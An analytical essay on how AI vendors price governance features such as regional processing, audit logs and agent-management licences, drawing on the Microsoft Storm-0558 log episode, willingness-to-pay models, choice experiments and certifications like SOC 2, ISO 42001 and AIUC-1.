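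If the bank spends $200,000 a month on tokens and restricts all processing to one region, it pays $20,000 extra. Both vendors let customers choose the location for each request, so the bank could pay the surcharge only on requests involving European borrowers. If those accounted for 15% of its usage, the surcharge would be $3,000. The bank couldn't buy European processing from Anthropic directly, but Anthropic's rate card lists the same 10% surcharge for regional processing through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Amazon's separate cloud for US government work costs 20% more than the global rate.

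Anthropic says that regional prices "may reflect dedicated regional infrastructure costs". This is plausible because a vendor that can send a request anywhere can use chips that would otherwise stand idle overnight on another continent, while a request confined to one region has to run on local chips, even when demand for them is highest.

But that cost should vary from place to place, and the surcharge mostly doesn't. Confining a request to the United States, where American vendors presumably have plenty of capacity, costs the same extra 10% as confining it to a much smaller region. OpenAI lists no lower rate for regions where it stores data but doesn't run its models, so a Canadian insurer that gets only local storage apparently pays as much as a European one that gets local processing too. Anthropic used to let organisations opt out of global routing, apparently at no extra charge. It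 moved those customers to the new setting, and they now pay the surcharge when they use newer models. The 10% probably covers a real cost in some regions and is mostly versioning in others.

For most buyers, the surcharge matters less than the choice of model. On the August rate card, moving from Opus 5 to Sonnet 5 cut the price of a token by 60%, six times the surcharge. A bank that sends its easier loan files to the cheaper model can save several times what it pays for data residency, provided that model handles those files well enough.

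### A separate licence for each user

Microsoft sells governance for AI agents as a separate product. Agent 365, on sale since 1 May 2026, lets a company list, monitor and restrict its agents. It works with agents on Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as Microsoft's, according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Agent 365 Goes Live as Company Unveils E7 Suite*.

Microsoft's list price is $15 a month for each user. It charges no extra fee for each agent, reasoning that every agent has someone who uses, owns or manages it. Licences for all 5,000 of the bank's employees would cost $75,000 a month, nearly four times the data-residency surcharge on all the bank's tokens.

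The bank might need far fewer licences, because Microsoft requires them only for people who use, manage or sponsor agents covered by the paid features. If that meant 200 people in the lending department, the bill would be $3,000. Microsoft recommends broader coverage and concedes that customers have "limited visibility" into which employees interact with agents, so the bank might struggle to prove that 200 was the right number. Miller (2026), in *Microsoft 365 E7 Suite Available*, expects Microsoft to eventually press customers to license everyone, as it did with an earlier suite.

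When vendors charge by the person, one licensed employee can oversee any number of agents, so a bank that replaced half its loan officers with agents could pay less for governance while having more agents to govern. Microsoft says there are no usage-based charges for Agent 365 "yet".

The $15 is also an addition to a bill that is already large. An enterprise customer must first have Microsoft 365 E5, the $60 suite of office and security software, or buy Microsoft's two main security and compliance packages separately. The alternative is to buy everything in Microsoft 365 E7. SAMexpert's *Understanding Microsoft 365 E7 Licensing* (2026) adds up the parts:

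| Part | List price per user per month |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 E5 | $60 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | $30 |
| Entra Suite, for controlling identities and network access | $12 |
| Agent 365 | $15 |
| Total bought separately | $117 |
| Microsoft 365 E7 | $99 |

The $18 saving is probably a little too high. Microsoft gives E5 customers a discount on Entra Suite but doesn't publish the amount. Miller puts the saving at $15, which implies that Entra Suite costs an E5 customer about $9.

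The E7 bundle makes it nearly impossible to say what Agent 365 costs. If the bank already pays list price for E5 and Copilot, it spends $90 a user each month, and E7 would add $9. For 5,000 users, the increase is $45,000 a month, compared with $75,000 for Agent 365 alone, and E7 also includes Entra Suite. Until 31 December 2026, customers who buy through Microsoft's resellers can get 15% off an annual contract for 100 to 9,999 seats. This lowers the price of E7 to $84.15 a user, which is less than the list price of E5 and Copilot together.

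Agent 365 therefore costs $15, at most $9, or less than nothing, depending on how the bank buys it. The last figure assumes that the bank gets no discount on its existing software, though a bank with 5,000 employees usually would. Such bundles also affect companies that sell only governance software, because they have no office suite to discount. Microsoft charges separately for building and running the agents.

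### Features at no extra charge

Some vendors include audit features without raising the price. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, resells Anthropic's platform at Anthropic's prices and adds CloudTrail, its standard audit log. Anthropic charged nothing extra for the 2026 safeguards that Wells Fargo praised. Microsoft gives all its cloud customers, including those who don't pay for Agent 365, an inventory of agents, an identity for each one, and the ability to block them.

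OpenAI lists no price for zero data retention on its API, but customers need its approval. This requirement can limit who gets the feature, as a price would, because a large bank with a compliance department can meet OpenAI's conditions more easily than a new company with three employees.

A free feature still costs the customer money to use. With zero retention, the example bank has to run its own storage and software, and CloudTrail's entries are useful only if the customer pays to keep them and employs people to read them. One engineer assigned to this work would cost the bank more than many of the fees in this section.

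### Microsoft's security logs

Microsoft charged extra for detailed security logs for years, and changed course after a customer that had paid for them discovered a serious break-in.

Microsoft's audit service for email and office software had two levels. Standard came with ordinary business subscriptions and kept entries for 90 days. Premium came with the E5 suite, or G5 for government, and kept the most important entries for a year. It also recorded more kinds of event, the most valuable being MailItemsAccessed, which showed when a person or program had opened messages in a mailbox. Without it, an organisation might learn that an intruder had logged in but not which emails the intruder had read. In 2023 E5 cost $57 per user per month and E3, the next suite down, cost $36, though the $21 difference also paid for many features besides logs.

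Members of Congress had already objected to this arrangement after the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020. Russian intelligence had got into several US government agencies through a tampered software update, and the members complained that agencies had to pay more for the logs they needed to investigate. Microsoft offered agencies some premium security features free for a limited time, but it kept the two levels.

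In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China began breaking into email accounts. It had obtained a cryptographic key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, tokens signed with that key also gave access to company and government mailboxes. The group got into accounts at 22 organisations and those of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

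The State Department detected the intrusion before Microsoft did. It paid for G5, which gave it the MailItemsAccessed log entries, and its security team had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that used them. The alert went off in mid-June, and the department called Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft then traced the other victims. An equally skilled team at an agency with standard logs could not have written the alert, because it would not have had those entries.

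CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and the FBI said in an advisory on 12 July that they knew of no other log entries that would have revealed the intrusion. CISA had been telling software companies since April to supply security logs at no extra charge, and its officials now pressed Microsoft to do so. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, compared charging for these logs to selling a car and then charging extra for the seatbelts. He later asked CISA, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to hold Microsoft responsible for the breach.

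Microsoft gave way on 19 July, eight days after it disclosed the intrusion. It promised standard customers more than 30 types of log entry previously reserved for premium customers, including detailed records of access to email. It also doubled their standard retention from 90 to 180 days, which is why Copilot's logs are kept for 180 days by default.

Microsoft had planned to start providing the expanded logs in September 2023, but federal agencies on standard plans had to wait until February 2024. That spring the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to study major incidents, concluded that the intrusion had been preventable. It recommended that cloud companies provide security logging as a core part of their service at no extra charge. In January 2025 CISA published a guide to using the new log entries, which many organisations had never had to interpret.

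Microsoft still sells a premium audit level with longer retention. For AI agents, however, it now lists "Audit logs and eDiscovery for agent activity" (eDiscovery means searching records for a legal case) among the features that cloud customers get without an Agent 365 licence. The same words appear in its list of paid features, and Microsoft doesn't explain how the two versions differ. The bank should compare them before relying on the free one.

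### Whether basic logs should cost extra

The Storm-0558 attack is a strong argument for including basic logs in every plan, because most of the benefit went to organisations that hadn't paid for it. The State Department bought the logs to protect itself, and its purchase exposed an attack on 21 others. Buyers who consider only their own risk will buy fewer logs than would be best for all customers. Customers also had no way to prevent this attack, since the stolen key and the faulty check were both Microsoft's. Charging for logs gives a vendor less reason to want every customer to be able to detect its mistakes.

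Vendors reply that logs cost money to store, index and support, and that customers who never read them shouldn't have to pay for them. The storage part of this argument is weak. If each employee generates 1,000 one-kilobyte entries a day, half a year of entries comes to 180 megabytes. At typical cloud prices of around two cents per gigabyte per month, storing them costs less than half a cent per employee a month, or about $20 for the bank's 5,000 employees. If indexing, backups and staff made the true cost fifty times higher, it would be about 20 cents per employee a month.

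The argument for charging extra is stronger for the services built around a log. Keeping entries for ten years takes twenty times as much storage as keeping them for six months, and full prompts and documents take up far more space than entries about them. Customers also want help preserving records for lawsuits, and a company that monitors logs for attacks has to employ people to do so. It seems reasonable to charge for this work, since it mostly benefits the customer who asks for it. A fair division would include the basic record and about six months of storage in every business plan, and charge extra for long retention and analysis. Microsoft adopted roughly this division after 2023.

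The case is somewhat weaker for AI assistants than it was for email. A record of what a bank's employees typed into a chatbot mainly protects the bank and its customers, and is less likely to expose an attack on another company. The case is stronger for agents, which can cause trouble well outside the organisation that runs them, as happened with the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

By this standard, Claude Team and ChatGPT Business fall short. A law firm with thirty employees can put confidential work into either but can't export a record of who did what, although providing one would cost the vendor pennies. Anthropic could find out fairly easily how much it gains by withholding the log. Its annual Team seat and its Enterprise seat both cost $20, so it could add the audit log to Team, change nothing else, and count how many Enterprise customers with fewer than 150 employees switched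 to Team.

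## How much buyers value these features

If Anthropic added the audit log to Team, it would learn how many customers had been paying for the feature, but not the most they would have paid. That maximum is a buyer's willingness to pay, the price at which it is indifferent between buying the feature and going without it.

For a governance feature, a simple model has three terms:

willingness to pay = expected loss avoided + profit from work the firm could not otherwise run on AI − running cost

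The expected loss is the chance that something goes wrong multiplied by what it would cost. The running cost covers storage, software and staff time, but not the vendor's price.

### The value of a log to the example bank

Suppose the bank is deciding whether to buy an exportable log for its general assistant. It expects a 5% chance each year of a serious data incident involving the assistant. IBM found that breaches at financial firms cost $6.29 million on average, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). If a log that somebody reads cuts the expected loss by 40%, it saves the bank about $126,000 a year. Storage and part of an engineer's time cost $100,000.

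The assistant saves each of the 5,000 employees half an hour a week. At $50 an hour over 48 weeks, that is worth $6 million, and the assistant costs $2 million, which leaves a profit of $4 million. (Only the breach cost is a real figure. The rest are guesses for the sake of the example.)

Whether the $4 million counts towards the value of the log depends on what the bank would do without one.

| Per year | The bank would use the assistant anyway | The bank may not use the assistant without a log |
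|---|---|---|
| Expected loss avoided | $126,000 | $126,000 |
| Profit from work it could not otherwise run on AI | $0 | $4,000,000 |
| Running cost | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Most the bank would pay | $26,000 | $4,026,000 |
| The same, per user per month | $0.43 | $67 |

For a hurdle requirement, the second term is much larger than the other two, so better estimates of incidents would hardly change the answer. Even a log that eliminated the entire expected loss would save about $315,000, less than a tenth of the profit from the assistant.

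Values of this kind can't be added together across features. If the bank's lawyers also insist on customer-managed keys, the keys look worth about $4 million too, because the bank would lose the assistant without them. But the log and the keys together are still worth only about $4 million. A vendor that surveys customers about one required feature at a time and adds up the answers will get a total far above what anyone would pay.

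The first term matters more for the credit agent. If there is a 2% chance each year of a $20 million discrimination case, and good records would halve the expected cost, those records are worth $200,000 a year, or $4 for each of the agent's 50,000 applications. A bank might well pay for a better log than the rules require for the credit agent, even if it wanted only the minimum for its assistant.

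### Why a required feature can cost nothing

Willingness to pay is a ceiling on the price. If only one vendor had a log, it could charge the bank nearly $67 a user for it. Once a second vendor offers an equally good assistant with a log, the two can undercut each other until the extra price for the log falls to what it costs to supply, perhaps 20 cents. The bank then keeps almost all of the $4 million.

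We would therefore expect a price near zero both for a feature that nobody wants and for one that every buyer needs and every vendor has. If a vendor removed the feature, its customers would leave only in the second case.

Competition doesn't always go this far. The bank may strongly prefer one vendor's model, and if all vendors reserve logs for their expensive plans, they have little reason to undercut each other.

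### What buyers have actually paid

Public contracts are the clearest. US federal agencies generally need cloud services that have passed FedRAMP, the government's security authorisation programme, or are going through it. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, announced that agencies could have Claude for up to a year for $1 per agency. The offer included a government version suitable for sensitive unclassified work under FedRAMP's demanding "High" level, according to GSA (2025).

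The price was partly promotional. FedScoop (2026) reported in August that the deals for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were about to expire with no public plan to replace them. According to GSA's *Buy SI* price list (SI is short for "Super Intelligence"), updated on 25 November, Google still charges $0.47 per agency, until February 2027. Anthropic now gives 40% off its token prices and OpenAI gives 50% off. Perplexity charges $0.25 per agency and xAI charges $0.42.

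According to GSA, OpenAI's discount also covers environments with FedRAMP authorisation, with no platform fee or minimum order. Even at half off, the authorised version could still cost agencies more if its list price is higher. These contracts fit the model's prediction for a hurdle requirement, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that vendors wanted some 3.5 million federal employees to get used to their products. The contracts don't show which explanation is right.

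Private purchases are harder to observe. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses prices and usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to hundreds of models, and usage records from Microsoft's cloud. Two of its four authors work at Microsoft and another has a post at Amazon. They found that a closed model, one that only its creator and chosen partners can offer, costs almost the same wherever a customer buys it. A bank can therefore choose the cloud whose audit tools it prefers without paying more per token. But the researchers attribute the uniform prices to contracts between the model's creator and the clouds. If that is right, the prices are weak evidence of what buyers would pay for the tools.

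Open models provide a better test, because anyone with enough chips can host one and set a price. If buyers value zero retention, hosts that promise it should be able to charge more for the same model. Demirer and colleagues recorded hosts' retention policies but did not estimate this premium, though they did find that faster hosts charged more.

*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* found much the same in September 2026. For a given model and task, the correlation between a host's price and its response time was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the more expensive host was always faster. Price had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.05) and none with availability. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that most hosts charge close to the official price for the most popular open models, so those models may carry little premium of any kind.

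Open models also cost 87% to 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores, yet they handled only about 25% to 45% of OpenRouter's tokens during 2025. Demirer and colleagues suggest privacy concerns as one possible reason, along with weaker brands, less customer support and differences in quality that the tests don't measure. I would not infer much about privacy from this gap. A bank can run an open model on its own servers, which is about the most private way to use AI, so strong privacy concerns could just as easily favour open models.

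In their data, legal prompts went to models that cost an average of $0.16 per million input tokens, compared with $1.40 for prompts about search engine optimisation. This runs against the idea that careful professions pay more, but most OpenRouter customers are app developers and start-ups, and legal questions on the site seldom come from a law firm's compliance-approved assistant.

Spending on sovereign cloud, which keeps data and infrastructure under a particular country's control, is far larger than spending on AI governance. Gartner (2026) forecasts $80 billion for 2026, with governments as the main buyers, followed by regulated industries and critical infrastructure. China and North America account for $63 billion of this. The total includes servers that customers would have rented anyway, so the premium they pay for sovereignty is an unknown fraction of it.

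### What people choose in experiments

Choice experiments, also called conjoint studies, can estimate how much buyers would pay for a single feature. Researchers show people pairs of imaginary products that differ in several features and in price, and ask which they would buy. They use many such choices to estimate how much each feature adds to a product's appeal and how much each extra dollar of price reduces it. If an audit log adds 0.6 and a dollar subtracts 0.05, the log is worth 0.6 ÷ 0.05 = $12.

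*Physicians' preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools* (von Wedel and Hagist, 2022) is probably the study whose participants most resemble business buyers of AI. It surveyed 114 German radiologists recruited through two professional associations. Of these, 58% were self-employed, so many presumably buy their own software. Each made ten choices between two AI tools, with the option of taking neither. They would pay about €5.16 more per scan for a tool that sped up the work by 50% instead of 10%. Whether the tool came from an equipment manufacturer, an established software company or a start-up made no significant difference. The tools did not vary in logging, privacy or certification, but the result for vendor type gives established vendors reason to doubt that they can charge more for their name.

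*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 choice studies of health AI from around the world. People usually cared most about how well the AI worked. Eleven of the studies included a privacy feature, which was never the most important feature and was the least important in five.

People cared about some kinds of control. In one of the reviewed studies, 533 members of the Australian public valued having AI assist with radiotherapy decisions, rather than having AI make them alone, at $79. They valued a say over the use of their data at $2. If hospital buyers feel the same way, they value a feature that proves a doctor checked the result more than one that proves where the data went. But most of the studies surveyed patients or the public, a few surveyed clinicians, and none surveyed a hospital's purchasing committee.

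A paper co-written by Sunyaev reports an experiment on cloud certification that seems to contradict these results. When 53 consumers chose which of ten possible assurances mattered most and least to them, privacy, security and availability ranked highest. The results probably differ because these consumers only compared assurances with each other, while the patients had to weigh privacy against accuracy and often cost. In vendors' surveys about trust, respondents also tend to compare assurances only with each other.

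Kheyfets (2018), writing about lawsuits over data breaches, points out that choice experiments measure what people are willing to pay, which isn't the price the market would settle on. The calculation also fails for hurdle requirements. If a compliance officer refuses every product without an audit log, whatever the discount, the choices put no upper limit on the log's value, so any dollar figure the software reports would mean very little.

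### What buyers tell surveys

Enterprises would pay 13% extra on average for "sovereign tech", according to GSMA Intelligence's *Tech sovereignty moves up the agenda*. That is a little more than the 10% extra that OpenAI and Anthropic charge for regional processing. GSMA Intelligence belongs to the trade body for mobile operators, some of which sell sovereign services. The average would also be 13% if half the enterprises would pay 26% extra and half would pay nothing extra, and a vendor would set very different prices in that case.

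Consumers give similar answers. In a survey of cloud users reported in heise's *Data protection trumps price*, 65% said that European servers and GDPR compliance mattered more to them than a low price, up from 52% in 2019. Only 39% would use European services exclusively if these were competitively priced. The two answers can be consistent, since American companies also have servers in Europe, but survey respondents can say that price is secondary without having to pay more.

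Assurance ranks lower when surveys ask about AI products as a whole. In a G2 survey, 84% of software buyers gave efficiency as the main reason to pay more for AI. The venture capital firm a16z (2025), which invests in AI companies, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 15 industries and found that they mix models to balance performance and cost. eWeek's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race* reports that in a later a16z survey, these executives named rapid gains in capability as a key reason for adopting Anthropic's models. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that over a third of companies in that survey prefer closed models because of data security, faster improvement and a shortage of in-house talent.

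These rankings are real evidence that buyers won't pay a large premium for assurance, but weaker evidence that they don't require it. A bank that considers only vendors with an audit log will choose the most capable of them, and its technology chief will truthfully say that capability decided the choice.

Figures for particular sectors are scarce and measure different things.

| Sector | Figure | What it measures |
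|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | $0.25 to $0.47 per agency, or 40% to 50% off tokens (GSA) | The price of a whole AI product under federal security requirements |
| Health | €5.16 per scan for a large time saving (von Wedel and Hagist) | What radiologists said they would pay for speed |
| Health | $6.64 million per breach (Baker Donelson) | A loss that controls might reduce |
| Banks and other financial firms | $6.29 million per breach (Baker Donelson) | A loss that controls might reduce |

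None of these sources gives a separate figure for insurers.

### Whether governance tools reduce losses

The first term of the model assumes that a control prevents losses. To support this, vendors most often cite a 2025 Gartner survey of 360 organisations, in which those that had deployed an AI governance platform were 3.4 times more likely to be highly effective at AI governance.

A ratio like that can appear even if the platforms have no effect, because firms that already govern well are more likely to buy tools. Suppose 100 of the 360 firms are well run, and 60% of these govern AI effectively with or without a platform, compared with only 10% of the other 260.

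| Type of firm | Has a platform? | Firms | Highly effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | Yes | 80 | 48 |
| Well run | No | 20 | 12 |
| Other | Yes | 30 | 3 |
| Other | No | 230 | 23 |

In this example, 51 of the 110 firms with a platform (46%) are highly effective at governance, compared with 35 of the 250 without one (14%). Platform owners are 3.3 times as likely to be highly effective, even though the software made no difference to any firm.

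Governance platforms may well help, for example because an accurate inventory is hard to keep in a spreadsheet. To measure how much they help, Gartner would have to compare similar firms before and after they bought a platform, or find a case where chance determined which firms got one. Effective governance also doesn't necessarily mean fewer losses. Gartner's other figure, a 20% cut in regulatory expenses, is a projection of what the technology could do.

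IBM's breach study has data on losses, but it covers only organisations that suffered a breach, 602 of them, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). Firms whose controls prevented every breach are left out, so the study can only show whether breaches cost less at firms that had a given control. Breaches cost about $226,000 less than average at firms with controls over who can log in to what, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), which notes that this is an association and that IBM sells such products.

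The best causal evidence comes from a hospital and predates generative AI. In 2018 a large American academic medical center used its monitoring system to identify 444 employees who had opened patients' records without permission. It emailed a warning to 219 of them, chosen at random, on the night of the violation, and did nothing about the other 225 until the trial ended. Four of the warned employees (2%) did it again during the seven-month study, compared with 90 of the others (40%) (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022, *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*).

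The trial took place at one hospital, and almost all the repeat violations involved the same patient as the first violation, which suggests curiosity about someone the employee knew. Culbertson also worked for Protenus, which sells monitoring software to hospitals. But the effect is so large that the main finding holds despite these reservations, and it weakens the case for selling logs alone. The hospital logged both groups equally, yet 40% of the employees who were not contacted committed another violation. The benefit came from acting on the log within hours. The bank's $126,000 saving also depends on the staff time included in the running cost, so a bank that cuts that time may lose the saving.

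### Signs that buyers care less than they say

Spending on governance platforms is a poor measure of how much buyers value governance features. It is less than 1% of spending on AI models and platforms, but it excludes logs that come with a subscription, and competition can keep the price of even an essential feature low.

Among the breached organisations in IBM's study, the share using AI governance technology fell from 39% to 33% in a year, and the share with strict approval processes for AI fell from 45% to 38%, as ComplexDiscovery reports. IBM studies different organisations each year, so individual firms may not have abandoned these controls. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that governance is a "critical necessity", unless that claim applies mainly to regulated firms and the sample contains many others.

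Employees often avoid the controls altogether. Security incidents involving shadow AI (AI tools the employer never approved) affected 43% of the breached organisations, up from 20% a year earlier. An analyst who pastes customer records into a personal chatbot evidently prefers convenience to an audit trail, though the bank might choose differently because it pays for a breach. Still, the analyst's behaviour suggests a drawback that the simple model leaves out. If logging and approvals make the official assistant slow or unpleasant to use, some staff will switch to unapproved tools, and the bank's logs will mostly cover the staff who were least likely to cause trouble.

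### An experiment that would measure the premium

No study isolates the premium that banks, hospitals, insurers or public bodies pay for AI audit trails. A good study would need to observe decisions involving real money, because answers to hypothetical questions on this subject are very unreliable.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) offers a way to measure what buyers would pay for a feature. Participants in a shopping experiment could bid up to 30 units for a label that revealed which AI systems had poor data security. A higher bid had a better chance of winning, and losers paid nothing. In the standard version of such an auction, a computer draws a random price, and anyone who bid at least that much buys at the drawn price. Bidders therefore do best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them. Suppose an audit log is worth $12 to a buyer. If they bid $20, they may have to buy it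 for $15. If they bid $8 and the price is $10, they miss the chance to buy it for less than it is worth to them.

A researcher could run this auction with people who buy software for regulated firms, but these buyers would be bidding with their employers' money and without the committee that normally has to agree. A vendor could run a better test on its ordinary customers. It would randomly assign new business customers with 20 to 149 employees, who currently get no exportable log on the cheaper plans, to one of five offers: no log, a free log, or a log at $2, $5 or $10 per user per month. The rest of the plan would stay the same. Detecting a fall in take-up from 30% to 20% between two prices would require about 290 customers in each group, or 1,450 in all, a modest number for a large AI vendor.

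The vendor would record each customer's sector beforehand, then track who signed up, who bought the log and who ever exported it. If clinics and small lenders bought the log at every price and didn't sign up when it was unavailable, it would be a hurdle requirement for them. If take-up fell steadily as the price rose, the log would more likely be a premium good. If most customers accepted the free log but never exported an entry, they probably wanted it for the paperwork.

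The vendor could also take the customers with logs, again choose half at random, offer that half a monthly review of unusual activity, and count incidents in both halves. That would test whether the hospital's result holds for AI. Serious incidents are rare, so the trial would have to count smaller ones, such as staff pasting in data they shouldn't. It would also leave out firms as large as the example bank, which negotiate their own contracts and would soon notice if a competitor had got the log free.

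## Certificates, outside audits and insurance as evidence of quality

A clinic that received an audit log in such a trial could open it and see whether it worked, but it had no way to check whether the vendor encrypts its backups, tests its agents before release or stops its own engineers from reading customers' chats. A buyer usually has to trust the vendor on these points or rely on someone who has checked them, such as an auditor, a certification body or an insurer.

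### Why a careful vendor might need a certificate

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Its example is second-hand cars, but the argument applies just as well to AI vendors.

Suppose half of all vendors are careful with customers' data and half are careless. A bank would pay $600 per user per year for a careful vendor's product and $200 for a careless one's. Supplying the product costs a careful vendor $450 per user and a careless vendor $100. A bank that can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average, $400. At that price careful vendors lose $50 per user, so they leave the market. Banks realise that only careless vendors remain and pay $200. Banks and careful vendors would both gain from trading at $500, but they can't because banks don't know which vendors are careful.

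Real buyers have some other protection, including vendors' reputations and the right to sue. A certificate may also help, but only if careless vendors don't get one too. Michael Spence worked out the condition in 1973, in a paper about why employers value educational qualifications. Applied to vendors, it is:

cost to a careful vendor < premium the certificate earns < cost to a careless vendor

In the example, a certified vendor can charge $400 more per user each year, or $400,000 for 1,000 users. A careful vendor already has the controls, so it pays only for the audit and some staff time, while a careless one would first have to build and run the controls.

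| Per year | Careful vendor | Careless vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Premium from the certificate | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Cost if the auditor tests the controls | $80,000 | $500,000 |
| Gain from certifying | $320,000 | −$100,000 |
| Cost if the auditor signs a template | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Gain from certifying | $380,000 | $380,000 |

With a real audit, only the careful vendor certifies, and the bank can safely pay $600. With the template, both do. Once banks notice, the premium disappears and the careful vendors leave again. (A careful vendor with only 150 users wouldn't certify in either market for long, since a real audit would cost it more than the $60,000 premium.)

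The condition is harder to meet when the certificate is a hurdle requirement, because a vendor without one loses the whole sale. A careless vendor that could sign up 2,000 users would earn $1.2 million from them, enough to cover $500,000 of controls and the cost of supply. If the audit really checks the controls, this is a good result, because all certified vendors have them, even though the certificate no longer distinguishes between vendors. If it doesn't, the hurdle mostly makes a worthless certificate more profitable to sell.

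### What the examiners look at

| Examination | Who does it | What they examine | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | A licensed accounting firm | The design of a vendor's controls on one date | The controls were suitable on that date |
| SOC 2 Type II | A licensed accounting firm | The design and operation of the controls over a period | The controls also worked, apart from any exceptions the report lists |
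| ISO/IEC 27001 | A certification body | The company's management system for information security | The company identifies, treats and reviews its security risks in an organised way |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | The company's management system for AI | The company does the same for the risks of AI it builds or uses |
| AIUC-1 | An approved auditor, with technical tests | A particular AI agent and the controls around it | The agent met the standard in the version tested |

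A Type II report usually covers six to twelve months, according to Wolters Kluwer (2022). A Type I report is quicker to get, and a start-up may need one to win its first large customer, but the accountant hasn't tested whether anyone followed the controls afterwards.

Vendors often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". Amy Pawlicki, a vice-president at the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which writes the SOC 2 criteria, objects to the phrase in the Journal of Accountancy article *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion, with the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. It can cover any combination of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, so two vendors with SOC 2 reports may have been examined on quite different things.

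The report is therefore much more useful than the badge. The example bank should check which products and criteria the report covers, when the period ended, and which tests failed. It should also read the list of controls that the vendor expects customers to operate. Even a good report may depend on the customer exporting its logs, which the bank could forget to do.

The SOC 2 criteria don't yet cover AI in much detail. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes an AICPA draft that would give accountants new points to consider on model monitoring, prompt manipulation, training data and automated decisions. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. Such points currently guide the accountant's judgement and are not separate requirements, so a report under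 the new criteria won't necessarily show that anyone tested a model for prompt manipulation.

The two ISO certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit in each year between full ones. Independent certification bodies issue them, not ISO itself, and the buyer should check that a national accreditation body has approved the issuer. The company being certified chooses the scope, which may be one office or one product line, and it can exclude controls if it justifies doing so.

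AIUC-1 is newer and covers only AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million and a plan to combine insurance, audits and certification for agents (Fortune, 2025). The audit firm Schellman became its first approved auditor in February 2026 (Schellman, 2026). Certificate holders include the legal assistant Harvey, the coding tool Cursor and the Big Four accounting firm KPMG. In October, the AICPA partnered with AIUC on an assurance certification for AI systems and agents, which they describe as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk (Bramwell, 2026).

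### A sound process and a sound system

An ISO 42001 auditor checks whether a company has assessed the risks of its AI, put someone in charge of them and reviewed the results, but not whether the AI gives good answers. A vendor whose model misstated the reason for one loan refusal in ten could still hold the certificate if it knew about the problem and managed it under its own procedures. By spring 2025 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all had ISO 42001 certificates, so a bank can't use the certificate to choose among them.

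A certificate for a company's processes still has some value, because a company with no process for finding faults will find fewer of them, and a bank examiner will ask about process too. But only tests of the system can show how it behaves. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against AIUC-1, makes the same distinction between high-level AI governance and the security of the agents themselves. It recommends that companies get a certificate for each, though it has a financial interest in this advice because it would be paid for both.

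AIUC-1 comes closer to testing how an agent behaves. It includes more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. That is a lot for a security test, but even if an agent passed all 5,000, we could be only about 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 0.06% of similar tests. At that rate, the bank's credit agent would fail on 30 of the 50,000 applications it handles each year. The real number could be much lower, because few loan applicants are trying to attack the agent, or much higher, because an ordinary application can go wrong in ways that no attacker would think of.

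The result also applies only to the version of the agent that the testers examined. If the vendor changes the model, adds a tool or connects a new source of data, the old result is weaker evidence. A certificate for the vendor's own agent wouldn't cover the one the bank built on the vendor's model, so the bank would have to commission its own tests.

### Whether certified firms do better

Most of the good research is about ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, which has existed since 1987 and has had over a million certificates in force at once.

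Certified firms tend to do better. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching firms that adopted ISO 9001 with similar firms that didn't. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and those that survived increased their sales and employment faster.

Better firms may be more likely to get certified, a problem similar to the one in Gartner's survey of governance platforms. Matching reduces this problem but can't account for differences the researchers don't observe. For example, a firm might get certified because a big customer has just promised it a contract on that condition, and then grow because of the contract.

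Ann Terlaak and Andrew King followed American manufacturing plants for eleven years in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006) to find out why certified firms grow. Plants grew faster after certification, but improvements in their operations didn't explain the growth, and the effect was larger where buyers had more trouble finding out about suppliers. This is what we'd expect if the certificate works mainly as a signal. It suggests that certification can help a vendor sell more, but it gives buyers only limited reassurance that certification made the vendor better.

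There is less research on ISO 27001, and the results are mixed. Hsu, Wang and Lu (2016) found no clear improvement in the performance of certified firms, while Podrecca and colleagues (2022) found gains in profitability and labour productivity among companies listed in the United States. Neither result shows whether certified firms have fewer breaches, which would matter much more to a bank than its vendor's profits. For cloud services, most studies examine how buyers interpret certificates, as in the ranking experiment with 53 consumers. Few measure what happens to certified vendors' sales or security.

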